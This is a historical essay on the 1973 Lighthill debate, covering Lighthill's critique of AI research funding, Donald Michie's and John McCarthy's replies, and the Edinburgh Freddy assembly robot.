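# Donald Michie's case for machine intelligence in the 1973 Lighthill debate

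## The Lighthill Report and the televised debate

In the summer of 1973 the BBC filmed a debate about artificial intelligence (AI) at the Royal Institution in London. Sir James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, argued for the proposition that the general-purpose robot, a machine that could handle a wide range of human tasks, is a mirage. The year before, he had written a survey of AI for the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of British university science. The survey, usually called the Lighthill Report, criticized much of the field, and money for basic AI research in Britain dried up soon after it came out.

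Donald Michie of Edinburgh had the most to lose. He had been a contemporary of Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and in 1966 he became director of Edinburgh University's new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*). "Machine intelligence" was Michie's name for the engineering and science of programs that learn, plan and solve problems. The other two speakers against Lighthill were John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist at Bristol who had worked alongside Michie in Edinburgh until 1970.

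### Why the SRC wanted an outsider

The first page of *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) gives the official reason for the survey. The SRC was receiving more and more grant applications in AI, from so many disciplines that it needed a view of the whole field. It already had specialist reports, but its chairman, Brian Flowers, also wanted one from a scientist outside AI with wide experience of interdisciplinary research. Lighthill promised only the impressions of a lay person after two months of reading and talking to people, and he called the result "highly personal".

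Money and some bad feeling lay behind the official reason. Most American researchers used a large Digital Equipment Corporation computer, the PDP-10 or DEC10, and Edinburgh was pressing the SRC to buy one, according to the overview in the online edition of the SRC's *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Sussex, the other main British centre, was also asking for expensive American hardware, and Bushell thinks the cost worried the council. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to studying the brain, had moved to the Edinburgh department with Gregory in 1967. Gregory took on the department's routine administration, and when he left for Bristol in 1970 his colleagues fell out over who should do it and over access to the computers. The university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group its own department.

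The survey's independence is open to doubt. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Lighthill sent Flowers his report in March 1972 and, according to the same papers, later claimed payment for thirty-nine whole days of work at £12.60 a day. The published version is dated July 1972 and omits his specific comments on British research. The SRC published it early in 1973 with comments by four other scientists, including Longuet-Higgins, who largely agreed with it, and Michie, who did not.

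Agar mainly argues that Lighthill was motivated by a career-long belief that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. Lighthill's biography supports this. He had been director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, and he held back the 1952 paper that founded the study of aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it so that aircraft engine designers would understand it. He thought that a good school of applied mathematics needs members in close contact with the places where people use its results. A scientist with these views would naturally ask who outside a branch of AI needed its results.

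Agar's argument explains much of the report but not quite its verdict on Edinburgh, as he notes himself. Michie liked large team projects with goals that industry might share, and he had helped to launch a company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language from his department. Agar leaves open whether Lighthill did not know of this or chose to set it aside.

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its motives. Category A was advanced automation, whose aim was to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech, translating, assembling products and proving theorems. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system. Its researchers built models of what brains and minds do and compared the models with data from biology and psychology. Lighthill considered both aims perfectly clear but thought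 they had little to do with each other. In his view, A was closest to control engineering and general computer science, and C to neurobiology and psychology.

Lighthill's category B, for "bridge" and "building robots", was the work meant to connect his other two categories, so the case for a single field of AI rested on it. He used "robot" to mean a device that imitates some human abilities but isn't intended to take over useful work from people. It might coordinate a camera and a mechanical hand, interpret a scene, use ordinary language or solve everyday problems, usually in a very limited setting such as a chessboard or a table top with coloured blocks. Researchers defended this work by arguing that it would produce results useful to both of the other categories. If it did not, Lighthill saw no good reason to treat AI as one subject or to fund it as one.

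Agar points out that Michie, in a survey for the SRC in the mid-1960s, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based brain research at the other, and a question mark on the piece connecting them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose work it did most to damage.

Lighthill's definition of category B also meant that it could keep little except its failures. Under his rules, a robot that proved useful on an assembly line would belong to A, and a program that taught psychologists something would belong to C. He expected such transfers, so a low score for B was partly a result of how he classified the work. The one exception he allowed was the new programming languages that had come out of work in A and B, which he praised for proving useful far outside AI.

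McCarthy complained that the partition had no place for his own work. *Outline of Debate Presentation* (McCarthy, 1973), his notes for the debate, defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He wrote that Lighthill had not recognised this even as a proposition to refute. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) still called the partition eccentric and wrote that the field had never accepted it. Michie also made a version of this objection.

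### The case against general intelligence

None of this refutes the considerable evidence that Lighthill collected. He reported that most of the researchers he heard from admitted disappointment with the previous twenty-five years, which he counted from Turing's 1947 paper on intelligent machinery. He also had letters from respected scientists who predicted an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check earlier promises of this kind before believing new ones.

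In category A, AI competed with ordinary engineering. A British firm had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and the regulator had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. AI had produced nothing comparable. Printed characters had been surprisingly hard to recognise, and handwriting seemed completely out of reach. Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies. Machine translation had cost enormous sums with very little useful result, as the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1966. Category C had done somewhat better, since computer models had helped psychologists to tell theories that might work from theories that could not, but there too people admitted they had been naively optimistic ten years earlier.

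Lighthill found the discouragement in category B "altogether more widespread and profound". Robots with a camera and a hand needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes against a plain background. The engineering needed for coordination of eye and hand was formidable, and the goal there was only what an octopus can learn. (He also wondered, tentatively, whether men build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. McCarthy's notes contain the retort that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist judge AI.)

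As a mathematician, Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. A program that has b options at each step and must plan d steps ahead faces b^d possible sequences. With ten options and six steps there are a million sequences, and a computer that checks a million a second finishes in one second. With twelve steps there are a million million, and the same computer needs eleven and a half days. A machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill was thinking mainly of stored knowledge, where the number of ways to combine items grows similarly as the store gets bigger, and he held that the explosion rapidly cancels any gain from computer power.

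The known remedy was the heuristic, a rule or estimate drawn from knowledge of the problem that lets a program skip most of the search. If a good rule leaves three options worth considering at each step instead of ten, the twelve-step problem shrinks to about half a million sequences, which take half a second to search. Lighthill accepted that heuristics succeed, but argued that people supply them, one subject at a time. His best example was heuristic DENDRAL, a program that infers a chemical compound's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the compound's molecular fragments sorted by mass. It did well because its builders had studied in great detail how structures and spectra are related. General problem-solving programs, he argued, had always disappointed on actual problems.

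Lighthill saw the same thing in chess. After about twenty-five years of work, and with computer manufacturers keen to pay for a spectacular result, the best programs played like members of an English county club, and masters beat them easily. These programs looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula that weighed its features. People had devised the formula and its weights, so in Lighthill's view they had supplied the intelligence, while the machine had contributed speed and reliability. McCarthy disagreed. He said that chess programs lose because they examine the wrong lines of play, not because they misjudge the positions at the end of those lines. He also saw no disgrace in reaching a good amateur standard after twenty-five years.

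Lighthill's argument is strongest here. I think few of his critics would deny that the successes of 1972 were narrow and depended on human knowledge.

The only remaining option was a machine that acquired the knowledge for itself. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion ruled this out too. For example, a program that got better at recognising words as it heard more speakers seemed feasible to him only for a vocabulary about the size of the ten digits.

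Lighthill dealt fairly with the best evidence against him. Terry Winograd of MIT had recently written a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out orders to stack them, queried orders that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about what it had done. The program had restored some researchers' faith in a unified AI. Lighthill praised the work warmly and devoted a postscript to it, but he observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about a few blocks. He argued that the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any extension to a much wider world. He expected the work to benefit mainly the psychology of language, which belonged to his category C.

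### What he forecast

Lighthill looked twenty-five years ahead, to about 1997, and his predictions were more guarded than the title of the debate suggests. He expected some areas within A and C to make very substantial progress, and each to form stronger links with its own field of application than with B. In A, he thought the automation of factory assembly was among the most promising areas, but he did not expect striking successes everywhere. Continued failure in B "may cause progressive loss of prestige", he wrote, and funding would eventually fall. Robots built for practical tasks would become part of A and those built as models of human thinking part of C, until people no longer thought of AI as one subject.

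Lighthill reported that students of the work on general intelligence had generally concluded that it was unrealistic to expect anyone in the twentieth century to develop highly generalised systems that could handle a large knowledge base effectively while learning or organising themselves. He agreed, and wrote that the general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He also raised the possibility that ingenious software would never be able to simulate the self-organising powers of the human nervous system.

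He gave no date for the arrival of such systems and did not say that they would never come. He wrote that speculation beyond the end of the century was too uncertain to be worth mentioning or to be the basis for any research decision. His forecast therefore left open whether they would arrive in the twenty-first century. It could still do harm in 1973, because the SRC had to decide what to support in the meantime.

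### The programme

The debate was part of *Controversy*, a series that the BBC and the Royal Institution staged from 1971 to 1975. According to the historian Rupert Cole, its twenty-nine programmes each lasted between 50 and 90 minutes and followed much the same format. A speaker presented a contentious thesis in the Royal Institution's lecture theatre, then a panel of opponents challenged it, followed by the audience. The discussions could become unruly. In August 1972, members of a women's liberation group took over the discussion of a programme on human evolution and walked out during the speakers' closing words.

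Lighthill faced three opponents alone in the debate. The listing for the BBC's *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage* names Sir George Porter, the Royal Institution's director, as chair and mentions an invited audience. The synopsis cites old predictions that robots would compete with or outstrip human beings in a wide range of activities by 2000, and describes Lighthill as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. The choice of subject focused the debate on category B and left out most of what he had written about A and C.

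Accounts differ on the date of the debate. Wikipedia gives 9 May 1973, while *BBC TV*, the page where AIAI at the University of Edinburgh keeps the film, gives June 1973. McCarthy's outline for his speech is fairly strong evidence for June, since the computer file is dated 22 June 1973 and he would hardly have been drafting the speech six weeks after giving it. The filming therefore probably took place in the last days of June, and the broadcast came later, after editing.

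McCarthy saw the edited tapes and wrote about them to Dominic Flessati, a producer of the series. The letter is dated 3 January 1973, but the year is a mistake, since the file dates from 3 January 1974. McCarthy (1974) had believed that a scientist with a case to argue and a producer who wants a good show generally have different interests, but he found no sign of this here. He called the editing fair and the result representative of what people had said, and he thought the shortening was on the whole an improvement. His one complaint was about a joke. Lighthill had remarked that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had replied that he did not identify the field of AI with his own career. The BBC kept the reply but cut the remark, which McCarthy regretted because a physicist or mathematician in the audience could have used Lighthill's pessimism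 about hydrodynamics to judge how much weight to give his pessimism about AI.

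## Michie's argument for a science of intelligence

Michie had answered Lighthill in print before the debate. The SRC published his comments with the report in its symposium by Lighthill and colleagues. On 23 February 1973, *Nature* published his longer article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), which grew out of lectures he gave in London the previous November. The article cites Lighthill only for the date of the field's birth, but it contains the worked examples that his comments lack.

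### A theory between automation and the brain

Michie thought Lighthill had misunderstood what category B contained. In practice, he wrote, the report used B for any experimental programming without an obvious use in advanced automation (A) or in the study of the nervous system (C). Computer chess therefore went into B, while a robot that packed parcels went into A. For Lighthill, what was left of AI without A and C was the building of robots, whereas for Michie it was intelligence theory, the attempt to work out general design principles for intelligent systems, natural or artificial.

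Michie explained the place of robots in this science with a comparison from Lighthill's own subject. Aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft engineers with students of bird flight. A wind tunnel is equipment for testing aerodynamic ideas. Michie argued that a robot is likewise equipment for testing ideas about perception, planning and action, and that judging the field by its robots confused the equipment with the science.

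Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, had already made much the same correction by keeping Lighthill's letter B but letting it stand for "Basic". Sutherland wrote that researchers in B investigate the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and look for the principles behind them. They need not ask whether a mechanism is the cheapest way to do a job, as people in A must, or whether any animal uses it, as people in C must. This gave B an aim of its own, so its value no longer depended only on what it contributed to A and C. Sutherland had a stake in the matter, since he too wanted an American computer for British AI. But even Longuet-Higgins, who sided with Lighthill on most points, had some sympathy with the new label. He thought that proving a theorem, planning a game of chess and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to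 need the same general skill.

The distinction also applied to one of Lighthill's best examples, the automatic landing system. Sutherland replied that a plane following a radio beam needs no intelligence. McCarthy agreed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, and said that AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip without radio aids, where the system had to tell the strip from a road by sight and watch for cows and potholes. Michie's own example was the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back. He called its software a masterpiece but did not count it as AI, because a few equations described everything in the spacecraft's world and the programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. He considered a walk to the tobacconist much harder, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet.

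The comparison with wind tunnels holds only if robots had taught researchers some theory, and Sutherland said they had. He said nobody had realised how messy raw pictures of solid objects are, or how much processing they need, until researchers tried to make machines interpret them. In *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report*, a set of notes from three weeks before the debate, McCarthy (1973) credited the robot projects with ending two approaches to machine vision: statistical pattern recognition and the perceptron, a simple trainable network. Both sorted a picture into one of a fixed number of classes, but to pick up an object, a robot needs a description of where the object is, which way it faces and what stands in front of it. McCarthy allowed that people might have discovered this without robots, but said they had not.

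This is good evidence that robots worked as test equipment, though McCarthy dismissed the perceptron too soon. Much larger neural networks descended from it now do most machine vision.

The comparison with aerodynamics was generous to AI in another way, because aerodynamics was a mature science and Michie admitted that its equivalent in AI was still primitive. A problem in his *Nature* article, devised by his colleague Robin Popplestone, shows how primitive it was. A blind robot hand operates in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can go to either place, let go of what it holds, or pick up an object at random from where it is. Everything "here" is red, and the task is to get something red to "there". The solution is to let go, go "here", pick up an object and go "there".

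A program can reach this plan by logical deduction from statements about the world, such as that nothing can be in both places at once. But it also needs statements about everything an action leaves unchanged. For example, if the hand lets go, every object stays where it was. These statements, called frame axioms, multiply so quickly that Michie thought automatic deduction unmanageable even in this toy world. A programmer could write a simulation of the world instead, but simple simulations are a poor fit for more complicated worlds. In 1973, researchers in intelligence theory could state this problem precisely and had several new programming languages for attacking it, but they had not solved it.

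Michie also weakened his case for a common science. Sutherland wanted the SRC to move AI away from its Engineering Board. Michie objected, and proposed that the Engineering Board fund the machine side of the subject and the Science Board the brain side. He reasoned that computer scientists ignorant of psychology, and psychologists ignorant of computing, both continued to make important contributions. Lighthill could have used the same fact to argue that the two groups did not need each other. Michie's emphasis had changed by *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990), which called the separation of the two sides a "shotgun divorce" and described cooperation between them as the essence of AI.

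### Knowledge against the combinatorial explosion

Michie and Lighthill agreed that the combinatorial explosion was the main obstacle in AI. Michie called it the AI researcher's natural enemy and wrote that almost the whole craft consisted of ways to combat it. McCarthy complained in his review that Lighthill treated the explosion as a fairly recent disappointment, when researchers had known about it from the start. Michie and Lighthill disagreed about the remedy, stored knowledge. Michie thought its use was central to the science, whereas Lighthill thought it showed how little the machines did for themselves.

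Michie's favourite illustration was McCarthy's mutilated checkerboard puzzle. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a board of 64 squares, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can exactly cover the 62 that remain. A program that works by trial and error places dominoes one by one and backtracks whenever it gets stuck. Even with only two ways to place each domino, there would be more than two thousand million arrangements. A board of 80 by 80 squares with the same corners removed would need 3,199 dominoes, and the number of arrangements would have nearly a thousand digits.

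Someone who knows two facts can prove without any search that the puzzle has no solution. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one white square and one black one. If both missing squares are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain, but 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The same argument works just as quickly for the 80 by 80 board.

The same thing happened in working programs. In a line drawing of solid objects with flat faces, each line can be labelled as an edge that points outwards, points inwards, or hides whatever lies behind it. In a fuller scheme that includes shadows and cracks, the simplest kind of junction, where two lines meet, has about 2,500 conceivable labellings, but only about 80 are physically possible. A program given those 80 can discard the rest before it starts.

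Michie's figures for DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill also admired, are more dramatic. The atoms of one compound, di-n-decyl ether, can combine in 11,428,365 ways. DENDRAL used its stored chemical theory and the compound's mass spectrum to reduce these to 22,366, or about one in five hundred. When it was also given the number of methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) from a second kind of measurement, only one structure was left. The program kept one list of fragments the structure had to contain and another of fragments it could not contain. It built each candidate piece by piece and abandoned it as soon as the next piece would require a peak missing from the spectrum. According to Michie, it now did better than postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of compound.

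Lighthill had already argued about chess that people supplied the knowledge, so the intelligence was theirs. The same argument is an obvious reply to all of these examples. McCarthy, not a program, had noticed that the colours mattered, and chemists had worked out which fragments were stable.

Michie accepted that game-playing programs relied on human knowledge. He described the formula that such a program uses to score positions as a way of "smuggling" that knowledge in. But he saw no reason to look down on this, since people also get much of their understanding of the world that way. He also pointed to a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which improved with experience until it played like a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. Michie thought this had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Samuel's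 program did refute them, but only for one board game. It did not settle Lighthill's doubt about whether programs could learn across a large body of knowledge.

Sutherland thought the rejoinder missed the point, because good heuristics express a deep understanding of a subject, and it is a scientific question how to write that understanding down so that a machine can use it, whoever had the understanding first. McCarthy added that most AI researchers expected to make progress on this question, which they called representation, before machines could acquire much knowledge by themselves.

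Their position is strongest where a principle holds for every subject. Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, doubted that there were many such principles but accepted that there was at least one, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had published in 1968. Their program looks for the shortest route through a network. For each unfinished route, it adds the distance covered, g, to an estimate of the distance still to go, h, and it always extends the route with the smallest g + h. They proved that if h is never too high, the first complete route the program selects is the shortest. Suppose it has found a complete route of 10 miles, while an unfinished one has covered 7 and has an estimated 5 to go. The unfinished route must come to at least 12 miles, so the program can drop it. The proof applies to every subject, although somebody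 has to supply new estimates for each one.

Lighthill was therefore right that the programs of 1973 owed their intelligence mostly to people, but that doesn't mean there was nothing general to learn from them. The more serious gap, which Michie conceded, was that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent a helpful way of looking at a problem, as McCarthy had with the colours. He considered inductive generalisation, which is forming a general rule from particular examples, the most interesting ability of all and the least understood. Sutherland likewise saw no solution in sight to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics.

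### Had AI paid its way?

Michie had a more practical argument for the SRC's Engineering Board, which paid for computer science. He wrote that AI problems were so hard that people who worked on them had to invent better programming tools, which everyone else could then use.

List processing was his first example. In most languages of the time, a programmer had to estimate in advance how much storage each set of data would need. A list-processing language lets data grow and change shape while the program runs, and allocates storage as needed. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon devised the technique for their AI programs in the 1950s. The conditional expressions in ALGOL 60, an influential general-purpose language, came from McCarthy's LISP, an AI language. They let a programmer write a value that depends on a test, such as "x if x is positive, otherwise zero". Edinburgh's contribution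 was POP-2, which by then ran on five main ranges of computer and had proved useful outside AI.

Lighthill had already granted most of this, including the value of list processing. Needham objected more strongly. He described list processing as "excellent for rich people with complicated programs to write", and argued that programmers had known about backtracking, the practice of undoing a failed step and trying another, long before AI languages offered it. Sixteen years earlier, in work on machine translation, he had met the idea that one cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning, and it was not new then. He thought AI researchers had done excellent work in packaging such techniques but had not invented all of them.

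In his review, McCarthy gave Michie only moderate support here, although he had invented LISP. He called AI's practical contributions significant but mostly peripheral to its central ideas. Other people might have developed the same tools without AI in mind, although they had not. The tools are a fair reason to think the money was not wasted, but a weaker reason to fund a science of intelligence, because a council that wanted better programming languages could have paid for those directly. Michie invited this reply when he wrote that the SRC should judge AI researchers by how far they advanced the state of programming.

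### How Lighthill did the survey

Michie's last complaint was about Lighthill's method. Lighthill's report names some fifty people whose published work, letters or conversation had helped him. According to Michie, Lighthill had read the publications of several leading Americans on the list (McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of MIT, Nilsson, Raphael and J. A. Robinson) but had not asked for their opinions. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one, so this was a large gap. He also asked whether Lighthill had given sources that others could check. McCarthy made a similar point in his review, writing that the report named many authors but no specific papers.

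The gap matters most in Lighthill's description of the field's mood. He wrote that reports from the world's centres for robot research were "all disenchanting", and Sutherland replied that a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression. Wider consultation might also have changed the picture of Edinburgh. Sutherland thought that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Michie wanted an outsider to challenge that judgement, and eleven American AI researchers did so in a letter to Flowers, the SRC's chairman. They called Edinburgh's work technically comparable with the leading American projects, according to a report in *The Times* reprinted in SIGART (1973), the newsletter of an American society of AI researchers. They were defending a colleague, but they knew the work. Lighthill's mathematical argument does not depend on whom he consulted.

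Michie gave two conflicting accounts of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh. In his 1973 comments, he asked whether Lighthill, if he meant his criticism to cover British robots, should not "have asked to see the experimental robotics work" while he was there, which implies that Lighthill never asked. In 1990, Michie wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot during the 1972 visit, but did not want anyone to operate it or the project's leaders to explain it. In both accounts, Lighthill did not watch the robot work, which is more damaging than whether he asked to see it. But Michie had reason to resent the visit.

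By 1990 Michie also objected on procedural grounds, maintaining that the SRC as a body had never commissioned Lighthill. Its Computing Science Committee had already reviewed the subject and chosen machine intelligence as an area for more support. Flowers read that review in draft, then asked Lighthill for a personal report. Michie compared this to sending a lone locomotive down the same single track from the other direction. But the official review had favoured Michie's field, so he was not a neutral judge of which document the SRC should have followed.

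### The debate of 4 July 1973

Writing three weeks after the debate, SIGART's editor dated it to 4 July 1973, slightly later than McCarthy's notes alone would suggest. This date is better supported than the May and June dates others have given. He expected the BBC to show the programme on 20 August.

The following account of the evening is based on the speakers' printed texts and on McCarthy's notes and letter, so it can describe the speakers' positions but cannot quote what they said that night. The best sources for Michie's position are the comments and the *Nature* article.

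McCarthy's outline planned a narrower argument. He thought that showing there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms, and that experiments can help answer them, should be enough to refute Lighthill. His main example was chess. Turing and other pioneers had shared Lighthill's assumption that a chess program's strength lies in how it scores positions, and the disappointing play of an early program by Alex Bernstein exposed the error. McCarthy thought this showed why experiments were necessary. He also planned to quote a Soviet colleague's remark that chess is the fruit fly of AI, and to ask whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants.

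McCarthy's position was close to Michie's, but he claimed little for AI's influence on brain science. In his review, he called AI's contributions to neurophysiology small and mostly negative, such as showing that a proposed mechanism could not do what its author wanted. He thought AI had affected psychology more, because psychologists had begun to explain behaviour by internal information they could not observe directly. Michie hoped for more, a body of theory that would serve both engineers and biologists.

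The evidence for Gregory is indirect. Michie and his colleagues credited him with much of the philosophy behind the Edinburgh robot, including the dictum that the cheapest store of information about the world is the world itself. On this view, a machine with a camera can look again when it needs a fact instead of storing everything in advance. Gregory also stressed that perception depends on internal models, which the brain uses to interpret what the eyes receive. Both ideas are reasons to run experiments that connect a program to a real scene. Gregory was a psychologist, so his influence on the robot is a counterexample to the claim that the two sides had little to give each other.

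Little written evidence survives of how Lighthill replied that evening. The most revealing statement of his aim comes from a 1986 interview that Michie quotes. Lighthill said that he had wanted to damp down enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, and to free each side for the development it really needed. This went further than doubting robots, because it treated the joint work itself as a distraction. Michie replied in 1990 that this doctrine looked like nonsense because it was nonsense.

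McCarthy was much harder on his own field than the word "refute" suggests. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* had asked him to review the report, and by March 1974 he was circulating a draft for comments (McCarthy, 1974). He wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he thought the field had partly deserved it. He wrote that too many researchers made a computer do something new and announced it without explaining what they had learned about the mechanism, a habit he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Others worked only on theories that suited existing mathematics, or announced general schemes of intelligence and published predictions that failed. He judged AI only moderately successful so far, with a rate of solid progress perhaps greater than that of most social sciences and less than that of many physical sciences.

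## Freddy and the loss of British funding

Lighthill found hand-eye machines the most discouraging part of AI, and the best-known one in Britain was Freddy, the robot in Michie's department. Robin Popplestone, one of its programmers, recalls in *The Versatile Assembly Program* that Stephen Salter built it in the early 1970s, with electronics by Harry Barrow. Freddy's best result came after Lighthill had finished writing his report, which matters in judging both whether such work was failing and how the report affected it.

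### How Freddy II worked

Freddy II had a heavy arm on a fixed overhead gantry. The table under it moved in two directions, which gave the robot the impression of moving through its world, as the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* puts it. Two television cameras watched the table, one from above and one from the side. Strain gauges in the hand measured its grip, the weight of whatever it held and any twisting force.

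In *A Versatile System for Computer-Controlled Assembly*, Ambler, Barrow and colleagues (1975) describe the most ambitious program they wrote for Freddy. They wanted a machine that someone could teach in a few hours to build a new object, then leave to work alone except for bringing it a fresh heap of parts from time to time. A small Honeywell computer with 8K words of memory (about 16 kilobytes) ran the motors and cameras. The main programs ran on a shared ICL 4130 with 128K words (384 kilobytes).

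To teach Freddy a part, the operator placed it under the overhead camera several times in each position it could rest in, and the program built up a description. A programmer then typed commands that made the hand pick the part up, turn it over if necessary and put it down in a standard place. Teaching Freddy half a dozen new parts took about two hours, and programming the assembly took about four more.

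The descriptions had several levels. They described a view of a part as a light region on a dark table, with an outline and perhaps some holes, and the outline as straight lines and arcs of known length and curvature. To test whether it had found the side of a car body, the program first compared the region's area with the stored area, and analysed the outline only if the two roughly agreed.

Matching outlines was harder, because the camera often missed a segment or ran two together. The program listed every pairing of a seen segment with a stored segment of similar length and curvature. It counted two pairings as compatible if the two seen segments had about the same distance and angle between them as the two stored ones. It then looked for the largest clique, a set in which every pairing was compatible with every other, so the remaining segments could still match if one was missing.

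Combinatorial explosion was a risk here too. In the worst case, n pairings can contain 3^(n/3) cliques that cannot be extended, which is 59,049 for thirty pairings and about 3.5 billion for sixty. The levels of description kept the sets small enough to search.

This is a modest exception to Lighthill's claim that people supply a program's knowledge one subject at a time. The Edinburgh team wrote one general scheme of regions, holes and outlines for every kit, and the machine filled in the particular parts from examples.

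When the operator tipped a kit onto the table, Freddy first laid out any parts it could recognise. It treated everything else as heaps and started with the smallest. If something stuck out, the hand gripped it and pulled. Otherwise the hand felt for the top of the heap and grabbed halfway up, then at the bottom if it came away empty. As a last resort it ploughed through the heap just above the table. Ambler and colleagues admitted that this needed some luck, but given enough time it had never failed.

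Freddy then put the parts together by touch alone. To build a toy car, it held a wheel in a simple vice and inserted an axle. It turned the car body upside down and pushed the axle into it. After repeating this with the second axle, it stood the body against a small wall and pushed on the other two wheels. To find a hole, the hand pushed, drew back if it met resistance, moved a short way along a spiral and tried again.

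An assembly took an hour or two and succeeded about nine times in ten. Freddy could also sort a single heap of seven car parts and six boat parts, and build both the car and the boat. The University of Edinburgh says this double task took about 16 hours and attributes the slowness to the limited computing power for controlling movement. The figure of an hour or two comes from the people who ran the robot and is probably the better guide to its usual speed on a single kit.

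Freddy's builders acknowledged that the parts had to be rigid and light in colour, and that the program stored flat views of them instead of three-dimensional shapes. While sorting, Freddy could recover from accidents because it kept taking new pictures, but if it lost hold of a part during assembly, it failed. A programmer had to specify the distances and forces for every assembly as numbers. The system did almost no planning, since the best next step was usually obvious. Ambler and colleagues suggested that AI had perhaps put too much emphasis on planning and not enough on "doing", which is awkward for Michie because he had defended robots partly as a way to test ideas about planning.

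### What Lighthill could have seen

Lighthill sent Flowers his report in March 1972, so he almost certainly visited Edinburgh before then. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) dates the first Freddy to 1969–1971, and Barrow and Gregan Crawford published a description of an intermediate "Mark 1.5" in 1972. The group was also publishing on how to match structures in pictures. But the assembly program took only a year to write, and the team first reported it at a conference in 1973, so Lighthill could not have watched Freddy build a car.

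In February 1973, Michie reported in *Nature* that Edinburgh's programs could pack simple objects into a small area, recognise a few things by sight and work out how to stack rings on pegs. According to a story told by National Museums Scotland, which now displays the robot, Freddy put the scattered pieces into a box and then tried to tidy away the box as well. In the same article, Michie described a robot at Stanford that was already assembling a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws. It worked without vision, following a sequence of hand movements that people had programmed in advance.

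Freddy assembled the car and boat later in 1973, when Eric Lucey filmed it finding, sorting and putting together the parts, according to Pat Ambler's recollections in the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories*. Stanford's pump was a real industrial object and Edinburgh's car and boat were wooden toys, but Freddy started from a jumbled heap of parts, which it had learned to recognise from examples. For robotics, at least, this supports the American researchers who told Flowers that Edinburgh's work was technically comparable with their own.

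Lighthill's verdict was a fair description of the work in early 1972. The Edinburgh team used light objects on a dark table because simple objects were hard to tell apart. Lighthill was less fair in treating this difficulty as a sign that the work would not progress. The team went from there to assembling the car and boat with about four person-years of effort.

Later work gives him some support, though. Ambler and colleagues listed the problems they had avoided, such as working out how a solid object looks from any angle, and wrote that each would need a major project of its own. Popplestone and Ambler later developed RAPT, a language in which a programmer could describe an assembly by the relations between its parts, such as one face lying against another, instead of listing hand positions. It was working well by 1980. In the mid-1980s the group tried to make it reason about small errors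 in the parts and in the robot's movements, but the University of Edinburgh records that this attempt failed because of a combinatorial explosion.

### February 1973

In a review published in June 1972, the SRC's Computing Science Committee marked machine intelligence for more support, along with the structure of computers and the theory of computation. Michie maintains that the SRC's governing Council endorsed this review and that Lighthill's report was never put before it, so the review formally remained the SRC's policy. The Freddy project was nevertheless cancelled, by his account in February 1973.

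This date rules out the televised debate as a cause, since the speakers did not meet until July. It probably also rules out the published report, which by Michie's account appeared in April. If Lighthill influenced the decision, he did so through the version of the report that had circulated privately among government departments and agencies since 1972.

Martin Lam, a former civil servant, suggests how Lighthill's report could have had so much effect without any formal standing. Lam had served on a government research board and on a jury at about the same time, and had noticed that the members of both were conscientious but didn't know what to think, and were grateful to anyone who expressed a strong view. He thought the report had swayed undecided committees in this way, especially through people who knew its reputation but had not read it. Michie's 1990 article was a reply to Lam's and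 has the same main title, *Lighthill 17 years on*. Michie names Sir Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of the General Electric Company and a member of the SRC's Council, as one who disagreed with the report.

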